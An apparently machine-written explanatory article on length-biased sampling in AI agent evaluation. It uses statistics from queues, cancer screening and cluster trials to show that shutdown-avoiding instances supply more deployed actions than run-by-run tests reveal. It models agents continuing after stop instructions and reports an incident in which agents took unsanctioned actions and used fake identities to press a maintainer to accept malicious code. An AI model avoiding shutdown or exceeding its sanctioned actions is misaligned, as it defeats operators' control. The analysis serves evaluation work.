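# Length-biased sampling in AI evaluation: why long-running, shutdown-avoiding instances count for more in deployment

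## Why a random moment usually falls in a long run

In length-biased sampling, an item's chance of selection is proportional to its length. This happens whenever someone picks a moment or step at random and then looks at the whole interval or run that contains it. Statisticians have long known the effect from textiles, queues and medicine. It also matters for evaluating AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision), because an evaluator can get very different pictures of the same agents depending on whether they sample runs or moments.

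An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model, with its own context and memory. A *run*, or episode, is everything one instance does from start to stop. An *action* is one step that affects something outside the model, such as a tool call that edits a file or sends an email. *Run length* means the number of actions in a run, unless the text says it means duration.

Suppose a company has logs of 100 runs. In 99 of them the instance took 10 actions and stopped, and in the other it took 990. An evaluator who draws a run at random gets the long one 1 time in 100. An evaluator who draws an action at random gets one from the long run half the time, because that run holds 990 of the 1,980 actions in the logs. Both methods are valid, but the first shows what a typical run looks like and the second shows where a typical action comes from.

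### The bus stop

The textbook version of this is the inspection paradox, also called the waiting-time or renewal-theory paradox. If buses reach a stop at gaps of 5 and 15 minutes equally often, the mean gap is 10 minutes. Long gaps take up 15 of every 20 minutes on average, so a passenger who arrives at a random moment lands in one three times in four. The mean gap that passengers encounter is therefore ¾ × 15 + ¼ × 5 = 12.5 minutes. On average they arrive halfway through it and wait 6.25 minutes, rather than the 5 minutes that half the 10-minute mean would suggest.

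If buses arrive purely at random, one per unit of time on average, a passenger who comes at any moment has an expected wait of 1, because the time since the last bus doesn't affect the wait for the next. *Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) also describes a plausible but wrong argument that the expected wait is ½, since the passenger lands at a uniformly random point inside an interval and intervals have mean length 1. Even people who know some probability theory make this mistake. The argument uses the mean of all intervals when "it is the instant and not the interval which is arbitrary". The interval around an arbitrary instant has mean length 2, which gives an expected wait of 1.

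Cooper, Niu and Srinivasan (1998), in *Some Reflections on the Renewal-Theory Paradox in Queueing Theory*, report that several eminent probabilists have published wrong results because of a version of this oversight. They explain that it is easy to miss because it often leads to a number that looks reasonable, whereas a false assumption in queueing theory usually leads to something absurd, like a negative probability. Similarly, if an evaluator reports that 1% of runs are long, nothing about the figure will look wrong to a reader who wanted to know about actions.

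### The density and the mean

Write X for the length of an item when every item has the same chance of selection, f(x) for the density of X (how common each length is) and E[X] for its mean. The length-biased density is

x f(x) / E[X].

In a long record of n items, about n f(x) have length x, and their total length is about x · n f(x). The whole record has length n E[X]. The probability that a random point falls in an item of length x is those items' share of the whole record, x · n f(x) / (n E[X]). The n cancels, leaving the formula above, x f(x) / E[X].

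To get the mean of this new distribution, multiply each length by its new probability and add up. Each length now appears twice in the product, once as the quantity to average and once as its own weight, so the sum is E[X²] / E[X]. The variance is E[X²] − E[X]², which lets one rewrite the result as

E[X²] / E[X] = E[X] + Var(X) / E[X].

For the buses, the mean of the squares is (25 + 225) / 2 = 125, and dividing by the ordinary mean of 10 gives 12.5 minutes. The variance gives the same answer: it is 25, which adds 25 / 10 = 2.5 minutes to the ordinary mean. For the invented fleet, the ordinary mean is 19.8 actions per run, while the mean length of the run containing a random action is 500.

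The size of the effect depends on how much lengths vary. Pal, Kostinski and Reuveni (2021), in *The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting*, sort the cases by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If all gaps between buses are equal, the coefficient is 0 and there is no bias. If buses arrive purely at random, it is 1, the gap a passenger arrives in is on average twice the ordinary mean, and the average wait equals a full mean gap. Above 1, the average wait is longer than the mean gap, even though part of the gap has already passed when the passenger arrives. In one of their examples the coefficient is √5, and their formula gives an average wait of three mean gaps (the text prints 1.6, apparently because the √5 was not squared). Arratia and colleagues point out that the length-biased mean can be any multiple of the ordinary mean from 1 to infinity.

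The average run length of a fleet is not enough to tell how far the run behind a random action differs from a randomly chosen run. That also depends on the spread of run lengths, and above all on the long tail. Cooper and colleagues show that when the coefficient of variation is above 1, adding the same constant to every interval at first lowers the mean length of the interval in which a random arrival falls, because the relative spread shrinks faster than the lengths grow.

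### One vote per run, or one vote per moment

An average over runs counts every run equally, while an average over time weights each run by its duration, so a run that lasts ten times as long counts ten times as much. Similarly, an average over actions weights each run by the number of actions in it.

Pal and colleagues describe a passenger who avoids the paradox by letting one bus come and go before she starts her stopwatch. Her waits follow the ordinary distribution of gaps because she always starts timing at the beginning of one. An AI evaluation that launches every test from a fresh start and counts each run once resembles her procedure. It gives a sound estimate of what happens per run, to the extent that the tests resemble deployment. But like her method, it does not reproduce what someone would find by checking at a random moment.

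The two averages can be very far apart in ordinary data. In his worked examples, Downey, in *Relay Races and Revolving Doors*, estimates that undergraduate classes at Purdue University had about 35 students on average when each class counts once, and about 93 when each student reports the size of their class. For American federal prisons he estimates a mean sentence of about 3.5 years across sentences, against 12.8 years among the people inside on a given day. Sentences of under a year make up roughly 45% of the total but only about 3% of what a one-off visitor would find. (He simulated both cases from published ranges and had to guess the upper limits, so the decimals mean little.)

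His example on reoffending is closer to what an evaluator cares about, since it concerns the share of people with a certain history. In a sample drawn from prison events, 49% of prisoners had served more than one sentence, but counting each person once lowers the figure to about 28%. The whole difference arises because people who return to prison generate more events.

### When length goes with the trait under study

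Cancer screening is the established example. Many tumours go through a period when a scan could detect them but the patient has no symptoms, and the length of this period is called the sojourn time. Aggressive tumours grow fast, so their sojourn times are shorter than those of slow-growing tumours. A single screening examination takes place at a random moment, so it finds tumours in proportion to their sojourn times (*The screening mammography paradox*, 2008) and picks up a disproportionate share of slow-growing ones.

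Suppose that equal numbers of fast and slow tumours arise each year, that fast ones are detectable for one year and slow ones for four, and that screening finds every detectable tumour. One round of screening then finds four slow tumours for every fast one. Patients whose cancer was found by screening will on average live longer than patients who came in with symptoms, even if early treatment has no benefit. The extreme case is overdiagnosis, where the tumour grows so slowly that it would never have harmed the patient.

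The statistical theory goes back to Zelen and Feinleib's 1969 paper "On the theory of screening for chronic diseases" (first page reproduced in Hanley, Liu and Saarela's 2016 *Fitting a Model of the Mortality Reductions Produced by One/Several Rounds*). Zelen and Feinleib divided a disease into a pre-clinical state, which the patient does not notice, and a clinical state, and modelled the time that early detection gains. Zelen's chapter in Nikulin, Commenges and Huber's *Probability, Statistics and Modelling in Public Health* (2006) gives the length-biased density in the form used above. It cites the 1969 paper for the result that the time left in the disease state at a random moment has the distribution that length-biased sampling implies.

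In Zelen's chapter, a case of disease that lasts for a time t is present on the day of the survey only if it began within the preceding t. Its chance of inclusion is therefore proportional to t only if new cases begin at a steady rate, a condition that the bus example doesn't make obvious. The same condition applies to a snapshot of a fleet of AI agents. If the operator started most of the instances this morning, a snapshot this afternoon will contain fewer long runs than the formula predicts. Drawing actions from complete logs avoids the problem, since a run with 990 actions has 990 entries no matter when it began.

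Researchers can allow for the bias without observing sojourn times. The plan for *An ongoing case-control study to evaluate the NHS breast screening programme* (2013) assumes two hidden types of tumour, one of which is more likely to be detected by screening and less likely to kill, whether or not screening finds it. The next step is to check how much the estimated benefit of screening changes under that assumption. A similar model with two hidden types of instance seems a natural starting point for AI agents.

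A doctor wants to know about patients, so a length-biased sample is misleading and needs correcting. But someone worried about what a fleet of agents does to the world may want to know about actions. For that purpose the length-biased sample is the right one, and a sample that counts each run once needs correcting instead.

### Survivorship bias is something else

Survivorship bias arises when cases that ended early are missing from the data and the analyst treats the remaining cases as the whole population. Length bias can occur even when no cases are missing, because longer cases contribute more to the sample.

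The invented fleet shows how length bias differs from survivorship bias. The long run is one of 100 runs, so its correct share by run is 1%. An action drawn at random from the full logs has a 50% chance of coming from that run, because it contains half of all the actions. This is length bias, and it occurs even though no runs are missing. Survivorship bias would arise if the company kept logs only for runs that got past 50 actions. The long run would then make up 100% of the sample, even if the evaluator counted each surviving log once, regardless of length.

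A snapshot taken at a random moment mixes the two, because it leaves out runs that have already finished and includes the others because they lasted. In a chapter in Nikulin and colleagues, Zelen derives the distribution of the absent cases. If new cases begin steadily over a period of length z, a case of duration t must start in the first z − t of that period to finish by the end. The finished cases therefore have a density proportional to (1 − t/z) times the original one, so short durations are overrepresented. As z grows, this bias disappears and the finished cases come to resemble the whole population.

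Reweighting can correct length bias if every kind of run had some chance of being sampled. If some runs left no record, the evaluator needs other logs or an explicit assumption about what those runs contained, because reweighting cannot recover them.

### From long runs to shutdown avoidance

Most long runs presumably have ordinary causes, such as a big job or a slow server, but some may result from shutdown avoidance, which matters more for safety. *Shutdown avoidance* is behaviour by which an instance keeps running after an attempt or instruction to stop it. Whether an instance does this depends on its *disposition*, meaning the probability that it behaves in a given way in a given kind of situation. An instance that avoids shutdown is less likely to end at any given moment, so its run tends to be longer, much as slow growth lengthens a tumour's sojourn time. Longer runs give the trait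 that the evaluator is looking for more weight among the actions.

The timing of shutdown attempts may matter too. Pal and colleagues show that rare interruptions that arrive at a constant rate occur at uniformly random moments, and so tend to fall in long intervals. If an operator tried to stop instances at random moments like these, the attempts would mostly fall in long runs. A test suite of short runs would contain few such cases.

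The statistics are well established, but no published study appears to have applied them directly to shutdown avoidance, so any calculation that does so is for now an illustration that depends on its assumptions. One such illustration uses the fleet of 100 runs again. It assumes that the 990-action run was so long because its instance carried on after an instruction to stop, and that each fresh test run has an independent 1% chance of showing the same behaviour. An evaluator who tests 20 runs will then see no shutdown avoidance about four times in five, although half of the actions in the logs came from the instance that avoided shutdown. For a real fleet, the evaluator has to find out what this example assumes, which is the share of deployed actions that comes from instances with a disposition that run-by-run testing rarely shows.

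## Choosing what the rate is a rate of: runs, actions, time or harm

If an evaluator reports that a model misbehaves "0.1% of the time", the figure could be a share of runs, of actions or of hours. Each choice gives long runs a different weight. Here, an action is *bad* if it is of the kind the evaluator is looking for, such as deleting a file without permission.

### Two averages and the gap between them

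N is the number of actions in a run, and θ (theta) is the run's rate of bad actions per action. θ is the instance's disposition to act badly, averaged over the situations it meets, so it depends on the job as well as the instance.

The *run-average rate* counts every run equally, which makes it the plain mean E[θ]. The *action-weighted rate* counts every action equally. A run of N actions contributes Nθ bad ones on average, so the action-weighted rate is the expected number of bad actions per run divided by the expected number of actions per run:

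E[Nθ] / E[N].

The gap between the two comes from the definition of covariance, Cov(N, θ) = E[Nθ] − E[N]E[θ]. Dividing by E[N] and rearranging gives

E[Nθ] / E[N] − E[θ] = Cov(N, θ) / E[N].

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, so

gap = correlation(N, θ) × SD(N)/E[N] × SD(θ).

The middle factor is the coefficient of variation, which also set the size of the effect in the bus stop example. The gap is zero if all runs have the same length, if all have the same rate, or if length and rate are uncorrelated. It is negative if longer runs tend to behave better, perhaps because operators cut off misbehaving instances early or because careful instances take extra steps to check their work.

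An invented fleet of 1,000 runs shows how large the gap can get:

| | Runs | Actions per run | Total actions | Rate per action | Expected bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short runs | 990 | 10 | 9,900 | 0.1% | 9.9 |
| Long runs | 10 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 400 |
| Fleet | 1,000 | 29.9 (mean) | 29,900 | | 409.9 |

The run-average rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% = 0.119%. The action-weighted rate is 409.9 / 29,900 = 1.37%, more than 11 times as high. The formula gives the same gap of 1.25 percentage points, since the correlation is 1 (there are only two kinds of run), the coefficient of variation is about 6.6 and the standard deviation of θ is about 0.19 percentage points. If the short runs had the 2% rate and the long runs the 0.1% rate, the gap would be the same size but reversed, with a run-average rate of 1.98% and an action-weighted rate of 0.73%.

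Evaluators see the share of a run's actions that were bad, not θ itself, and averaging those shares across runs can mislead if a bad action ends the run. Suppose every action of every instance has a 0.1% chance of being bad, and runs stop only when a monitor catches the first bad action. A run that ends at its fifth action then has a share of 20%. Over many runs, the average share is about 0.69%, seven times the true rate, even though all the instances are identical. Dividing total bad actions by total actions gives the correct 0.1%.

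### Exposure and disposition

A long run has more chances to go wrong. If every action independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, the chance of at least one bad action in n actions is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1% for a run of 10 actions and about 86% for a run of 2,000. The instances in these two runs have the same disposition and differ only in *exposure*, the number of chances they had. So even if most long runs in a log contain an incident and hardly any short ones do, this doesn't show that the instances in the long runs had worse dispositions.

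Incidents per run can also hide a large difference in the number of bad actions. In the invented fleet, about 2.0% of runs would contain at least one bad action. If the ten long runs had the same 0.1% rate as the short ones, that figure would only drop to about 1.9%, because most runs of 2,000 actions would contain a bad action anyway. But the expected number of bad actions would drop from 410 to 30.

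An evaluator can control for exposure by dividing bad actions by total actions separately for each band of run lengths. In the fleet, this gives rates of 0.1% for short runs and 2% for long ones. The rates may differ because long runs contain harder situations or because the instance changes as its context fills up. Comparing the first 10 actions of long runs with the 10 actions of short ones would help distinguish these explanations. A difference at the start points to the job or the instance, while one that only appears later points to something that happens during the run. In this fleet, the long runs would supply only 100 early actions, with about two bad ones expected if the rate was 2% from the start, so a real evaluator would need far more long runs.

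The same problem arises in research on how often agents fail at tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by how long a human would need. Under this model, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long. Longer tasks fail more often only because they contain more steps that can go wrong.

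Later analyses, including one by Ord himself, found that the failure rate seems to decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data behind this conclusion can't support it. If some tasks are much harder than others, the hard ones account for most of the early failures, and most successes at long lengths come from the easy ones. The curve of success against length then flattens, as it would if the failure rate declined during each task. When the curve has the usual shape, the rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising.

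Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. If runs are independent and the failure rate within each task is constant, two runs of a task both succeed as often as a single run of a task twice as long. If the failure rate rises during the task, the matching length is less than double. Zhao applied this to data from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. In the older of two data releases, the results for all five frontier models were evidence against a constant or falling failure rate. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Both results depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, and runs launched together may share faults that make a rising rate look more likely than it is.

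This work is about failure rather than misbehaviour, but an evaluator who plots incidents against run length faces the same ambiguity. Repeating each job several times would at least show whether the incidents keep coming from the same jobs.

A real incident shows how much the choice of unit matters. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on cyber security challenges, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8% of runs, but most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and nine of its 43 runs were affected, compared with one of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Calculating an action-weighted rate would also require the total number of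 actions in all 122 runs. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

### The same choice in medical trials

Statisticians who design medical trials have worked through this choice in detail. Some trials randomise whole hospitals, known as clusters, instead of individual patients. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, distinguish a *participant-average* effect, which counts every patient equally, from a *cluster-average* effect, which counts every hospital equally. In their fictional trial, a treatment has an effect of 5 in three hospitals with 10 patients each and an effect of 1 in three hospitals with 100 each. The average over hospitals is 3 and the average over patients is about 1.4. If we treat runs as hospitals and actions as patients, the hospital average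 corresponds to the run-average rate and the patient average to the action-weighted rate.

The two averages can differ when there is *informative cluster size*, meaning that outcomes or treatment effects depend on how many patients a cluster has. If a trial measures the effect as a difference, the averages differ only when the effect itself varies with cluster size, not merely because large hospitals have sicker patients. But when an evaluator estimates a plain rate of bad actions, any link between run length and the rate makes the averages differ.

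Kahan, Blette and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, re-analysed a trial of a sedation protocol for children on ventilators, with 2,449 patients in 31 clusters of 12 to 272. For one side effect, noisy breathing after doctors remove the breathing tube, they compared the odds under the protocol with the odds under usual care. Depending on which quantity they estimated, the odds ratio was as low as 1.38 (p = 0.17) or as high as 1.83 (p = 0.03). Part of that range comes from whether they compared the treatment groups as a whole or within each cluster first. With that choice held fixed, giving each cluster equal weight produced 1.38 and giving each patient equal weight produced 1.65 (p = 0.04). Only the second result is statistically significant at the conventional 5% threshold.

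The effect seemed stronger in the larger clusters, with an odds ratio of 2.26 against 1.15 in the smaller ones. But the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), so the trial doesn't establish that cluster size was informative. Blette and Kahan (2025) have since developed formal tests for this in *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials*. Someone with fleet logs could similarly test whether the rate of bad actions varies with run length. With only ten long runs, though, such a test could easily miss a large difference, so a null result would be a poor reason to ignore the choice of unit.

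The choice matters little in many datasets. *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the two averages for 17 outcomes of a blood transfusion trial and found that they differed by more than 10% for five. That trial had only six hospitals, and the largest had about twice as many patients as the smallest. Run lengths can differ by a factor of hundreds, which makes the middle factor in the covariance formula much larger.

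Another warning from the trial literature is that mixed-effects models, a standard tool for grouped data, by default choose weights for statistical precision. In the linear case, a cluster of size n gets a weight of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ measures how alike the members of a cluster are. Every patient counts equally if ρ is 0, and every cluster does if ρ is 1. For values in between, the model estimates neither the patient average nor the cluster average when cluster size is informative. Suppose an analyst uses these weights, with ρ at 0.01, to estimate the average rate in the invented fleet. A run of 2,000 actions then counts about 10 times as much as a run of 10 actions, rather than 200 times as much or the same. The estimate is about 0.28%, far below the action-weighted 1.37% and more than double the run-average 0.119%.

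The hospital analogy fails when an evaluator compares two models, because a hospital's size is usually settled before treatment begins, whereas a model partly determines how long its own runs last. Suppose a second model has the same rates as the first, 0.1% in short runs and 2% in long ones, but takes 4,000 actions in each long run. Its action-weighted rate is then 1.62%, compared with 1.37% for the first model. The second model does take more bad actions, but its rate is no worse in either kind of run. Applying both models' rates to the same mix of run lengths gives the same overall rate, which shows that the difference comes from the length of the runs.

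### What a sample of tool calls represents

Some published figures on deployed agents are already action-weighted. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes 998,481 tool calls, sampled call by call from customers of Anthropic's public API. It lists as a limitation that this method overrepresents deployments that make many calls in sequence, such as software projects with repeated file edits, relative to those that need only a few. The sample therefore reflects the volume of activity and not necessarily the distribution of deployments.

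Nearly half of the calls in the sample came from software engineering, but software engineering's share of deployments could be much lower if coding agents make more calls than others. Similarly, Anthropic estimates that 73% of calls appear to have a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8% of actions appear irreversible, but the corresponding shares of deployments may be different.

Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, so it doesn't know which calls belong to the same run. Its API figures can still answer questions about actions, but they can't be converted into run averages. In its own product Claude Code, Anthropic can follow whole sessions and measure how long each turn lasts, but that is a single product used mostly for programming. An operator who wants both per-action and per-run averages has to log a run identifier with every action.

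### Which decision needs which rate

Kahan and colleagues choose the unit by asking what the trial is for. In their 2022 paper they discuss a programme to improve emergency abdominal surgery. To find out how many lives it saves, they would count every patient equally. To find out whether it gets hospitals to have a senior surgeon in the theatre, they would consider counting every hospital equally, because that outcome measures a change in the hospital's practice. The questions about a fleet of agents divide up in a similar way:

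| Question | Rate | In the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Will a customer's next job include a bad action? | Share of runs with at least one | 2.0% |
| What is the average rate across runs? | Run-average rate | 0.119% |
| How many bad actions will the fleet take? | Action-weighted rate × number of actions | 1.37% × 29,900 ≈ 410 |
| How many alerts will reviewers face per shift? | Bad actions per hour | Depends on speed |
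| How much damage will the fleet do? | Harm per action | Depends on the harm of each action |

If the customer in the first row knows roughly how long their job will take, they should use the rate for jobs of that length. The 2.0% is an average over short jobs, where the rate is about 1%, and long jobs, where it is nearly 100%, so it isn't accurate for either kind.

A rate per hour is useful for anything people have to staff or that grows with elapsed time, such as how long an instance holds a password. But it also changes when the hardware or software gets faster. Anthropic mentions a fast mode for one of its models that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If generating output were the only thing that took time, a fleet that switched to this mode would take 2.5 times as many bad actions per hour, while its rate per action stayed the same. An instance that waits overnight for a server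 adds hours to the denominator but no actions, which makes the fleet look safer per hour.

The action-weighted rate seems the best starting point for deciding whether to deploy a model at scale, since side effects come from actions. Evaluators should report it alongside the run-average rate, with the number of runs and actions behind each. The choice of unit makes little difference to the estimate if the two rates are close, but if they are far apart, evaluators should look more closely at the long runs.

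### When actions differ in harm

The action-weighted rate counts a mislabelled file and a deleted database as one bad action each. If the bad actions in long runs were mostly trivial, giving them extra weight would exaggerate the danger.

A *harm-weighted rate* measures the expected harm per action, E[H] / E[N], where H is the total harm done in a run and N is the number of actions. Each bad action is scored by the harm it does, and every other action scores zero. The rate equals the action-weighted rate multiplied by the average harm of a bad action. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a similar split for its safety score, multiplying the probability that an agent violates a constraint by the expected severity of a violation, but it counts by task instead of by action.

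In the invented fleet, the long runs produce 400 expected bad actions and the short runs 9.9. The short runs would do more total harm only if their bad actions were, on average, more than 40 times as harmful as those in the long runs. An evaluator can often judge whether such a ratio is plausible without measuring the exact harm of any single action.

Computing a rate of harm requires scores that can be meaningfully added up, and a ranking alone doesn't provide them. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act in physical settings, used two language models to score the severity of hazards from 1 to 10. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.94, and human judges agreed with the resulting order in 93% of 30 comparisons. But suppose the bad actions in the fleet's short runs are all "severe" and those in its long runs are all "low". If severe counts as 4 and low as 1, the long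 runs do about ten times as much harm as the short ones. If severe counts as 1,000 and low still counts as 1, the ranking is unchanged, but the short runs do about 25 times as much harm as the long ones. Anthropic likewise cautions that its own 1-to-10 risk scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one action in absolute terms.

The scores also need to cover every bad action. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades what tool-using agents did on a scale from L0 to L6, but its judges score only the worst outcome in each episode. A run with forty L4 actions therefore gets the same grade as a run with one. The exposure problem also returns, because longer runs have more chances to include something serious and so tend to get more severe grades.

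Criminologists have built a working harm-weighted count. Sherman, Neyroud and Neyroud (2016), in *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index*, argue that counting all crimes as equal distorts risk assessment and resource allocation. Their index weights each type of crime by the starting point for its sentence in official guidelines, and adds up the resulting days of imprisonment. The weight reflects the offence, not the offender's record. The same rule would suit AI agents, because increasing the weight for an instance's bad history or long run would count that fact twice.

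The University of Cambridge's *The Cambridge Crime Harm Index (CCHI)* says that Sherman and colleagues require any such index to meet a democratic standard, be reliable and cost its users very little. Language models can probably produce cheap and fairly consistent scores for AI actions. The democratic standard is harder to meet, because there is no equivalent of sentencing guidelines for agents' actions, and a developer that picks its own harm weights can make its fleet look better.

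Adding up harms also assumes that each action's harm can be scored separately. In the AISI incident, an agent created fake identities and used them to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Creating an account does little harm by itself, but here it enabled the pressure that followed. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's investigation has found no real-world harm. The episode would therefore score at or near zero on realised harm but near the top on potential harm. An evaluator has to decide beforehand which kind of harm to measure, and whether to score single actions or connected sequences.

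Even with good weights, a few extreme events can dominate the average, and a short evaluation will usually contain none of them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because the main concern with violations is rare, extreme cases. For the same reason, it seems better to publish the action-weighted rate separately for each level of severity than to combine the levels into one harm figure. Readers can then apply their own weights.

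## How shutdown avoidance raises an instance's share of the actions

Shutdown avoidance alone can create a link between run length and disposition. The strength of this link depends on how often operators try to stop instances and how many runs would have ended soon anyway. The numbers in the following example are invented.

### Two ways for a run to end

The *ending rate*, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance per unit of time that an ongoing run ends. Suppose that runs finish by themselves at a constant rate of c per hour, because the job is done or the instance gives up, and that operators try to stop them at a constant rate of s per hour. A *complying* instance stops whenever an operator tells it to, so its ending rate is c + s. An *avoiding* instance continues after a stop attempt with probability q, so stop attempts end its run at a rate of s(1 − q), and its ending rate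 is c + s(1 − q).

If a run has a constant ending rate λ, the chance that it is still going after t hours is e^(−λt). Adding up those chances over all t gives a mean length of 1/λ. The mean length of avoiding runs divided by the mean length of complying runs is therefore

R = (c + s) / (c + s(1 − q)).

If avoiding instances make up a share p of all starts, their share of the total running time is

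pR / (pR + 1 − p).

This is also their share of the actions if both kinds of instance act at the same pace. If avoiding instances took twice as many actions per hour, the calculation would have to use 2R instead of R.

If c = 0.01 and s = 0.04 per hour, q = 0.9 and p = 1%, complying runs end at a rate of 0.05 per hour and last 20 hours on average. Avoiding runs end at a rate of 0.014 per hour and last about 71 hours on average. The ratio of these averages, R, is 3.6, so the avoiding instances take 3.5% of the actions.

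This correction can matter more for bad actions. Suppose avoiding instances have the 2% rate of bad actions that the long runs had in the fleet of 1,000, and complying instances have the 0.1% rate. The run-average rate is again 0.119%, while the action-weighted rate is 0.166%. Avoiding instances, which are 1% of starts, then account for 42% of all bad actions.

If no run ever finished by itself, c would be 0 and R would be 1/(1 − q), or 10. The avoiding instances would then take 9.2% of the actions. Also raising q to 0.99 brings R to 100 and their share to 50%. So the first fleet, in which one run in 100 contained half of the actions, requires both an instance that almost always avoids shutdown and jobs that almost never finish by themselves.

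### What keeps the ratio down

An instance that avoids every stop attempt still ends at the rate c, because its job runs out. R therefore can't exceed (c + s)/c, which is 5 in the example and gives a share of 4.8%. This ceiling is 1 divided by c/(c + s), the fraction of complying runs that finish by themselves. If four complying runs in five finished by themselves instead of one in five, R could be at most 1.25, and even perfect shutdown avoidance would barely raise an instance's share of the actions.

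Some deployments may be close to that end. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. If turns were whole runs with constant ending rates, R could be at most about 1.1. But a turn is only the stretch between Claude starting work and stopping, and a session can have many. Many interruptions also aren't attempts at shutdown. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

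The ceiling also depends on the ending rates being constant. Suppose that nine runs in ten finish on their own after one minute, and that operators stop the tenth after 10 minutes when it would have run for 100 in total. Complying instances then average 1.9 minutes and instances that ignore all interruptions average 10.9, so R is 5.7 even though 90% of runs finish on their own. Before using the ceiling, an operator should check whether stop attempts are concentrated in the jobs with the most time left to run.

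A hard time limit also bounds the effect. With a limit of 24 hours, complying runs in the main example average 14.0 hours and avoiding runs 20.4, which brings R down to 1.5. Even an instance that never finished and never obeyed would run for only 24 hours, for a ratio of 1.7. This works only if the instance can't avoid the limit, so something outside its control, such as a cloud platform that ends the process, has to enforce it.

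Operators may also notice that a stop attempt has failed. The calculation so far assumes that they try again at the same rate, once every 25 hours on average. Suppose they always notice and cut off the instance within an hour. An avoiding instance has an 80% chance of facing a stop attempt before it finishes and a 90% chance of getting past it, so it gains at most 0.72 hours on average, and R is at most 1.04. A large R therefore requires avoidance that operators don't notice or can't override.

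R and the avoiding share can both rise even when a shutdown procedure stops avoiding runs sooner, so the procedure should not be judged by these measures alone. If operators in the main example doubled their stop attempts, avoiding runs would shorten from 71 hours to 56, but complying runs would shorten by a larger proportion. As a result, R would rise from 3.6 to 5 and the avoiding share from 3.5% to 4.8%.

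### Who is left after 100 hours

The share of avoiding instances among the runs still going rises with age, because complying runs drop out faster. With 100,000 starts, the same example gives:

| Hours since start | Avoiding runs still going | Complying runs still going | Avoiding share | Chance that a stop attempt fails | Pooled ending rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% | 0.9% | 0.050 |
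| 50 | 497 | 8,126 | 6% | 5% | 0.048 |
| 100 | 247 | 667 | 27% | 24% | 0.040 |
| 150 | 122 | 55 | 69% | 62% | 0.025 |
| 200 | 61 | 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 0.016 |

An evaluator who starts fresh runs and tries to stop each one once will see 0.9% of the attempts fail. Across all stop attempts in deployment the figure is 3.1%, since more attempts fall in the longer runs. For runs that have reached 100 hours, it is 24%. All these rates are correct for the same fleet, and no instance in it ever changes. (The oldest runs are also very few: only about 65 of the 100,000 reach 200 hours.)

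The last column of the table is the *pooled ending rate*, the rate at which runs of a given age end when the two kinds are counted together. It falls by two thirds over 200 hours because the instances that are easy to stop have already ended. Someone who saw only this column could mistake the fall for instances getting harder to stop as they get older.

Demographers know this effect well from death rates. Their standard tool is the frailty model, in which each individual has an unobserved level of risk, called frailty, that multiplies a common death rate. Vaupel, Manton and Stallard introduced the term in *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality* (1979). The population's death rate at any age is the common rate multiplied by the average frailty of the survivors. Because frail people tend to die first, this average falls with age, and the population's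 death rate rises more slowly than any individual's, or even declines.

*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) gives an example in which the rate at which released prisoners reoffend declines with time since release. Two groups with fixed rates of 0.06 and 0.01 can produce the same curve if 80% of people start in the higher-rate group, so the decline doesn't show that each person becomes less likely to reoffend. By the paper's formula, the pooled rate starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 after 75 units of time.

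The speed of the decline has an exact expression. Vaupel and Missov (2014), in *Unobserved population heterogeneity*, show that

change in the pooled rate = average change in the individual rates − variance of the individual rates,

where the average and the variance cover only those still alive at that age. In the AI example the individual rates never change, so the pooled rate falls at a speed equal to the variance. The variance is largest when the two kinds of run are equally common, at about 128 hours, and that is where the pooled rate drops fastest.

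The same pattern appears when risk varies smoothly across a population instead of splitting it into two distinct groups. *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, by Vaupel and Yashin, models individual risk with a gamma distribution that has a mean of 1. When 5% of the population is left, the death rate of someone with average initial risk is 1.35 times the pooled rate if the variance of risk is 0.1, and 20 times if the variance is 1. A fleet in which the ability to avoid shutdown varied by degrees would therefore show the same pattern, and more strongly if the variance were larger.

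Turn lengths in Claude Code suggest that the pooled ending rate falls as turns run longer. Anthropic reports that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. If the ending rate were constant, one turn in a thousand would last more than about 7.5 minutes, but the actual figure rose to over 45 minutes. A mixture of quick edits and large projects would also produce this pattern, so it isn't evidence of shutdown avoidance.

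An operator who investigates each long run after it finishes would underestimate how many of the current runs are hard to stop. At 100 hours, shutdown-avoiding instances make up 27% of the runs still going but only 9% of the runs that end at that moment, because they end less often.

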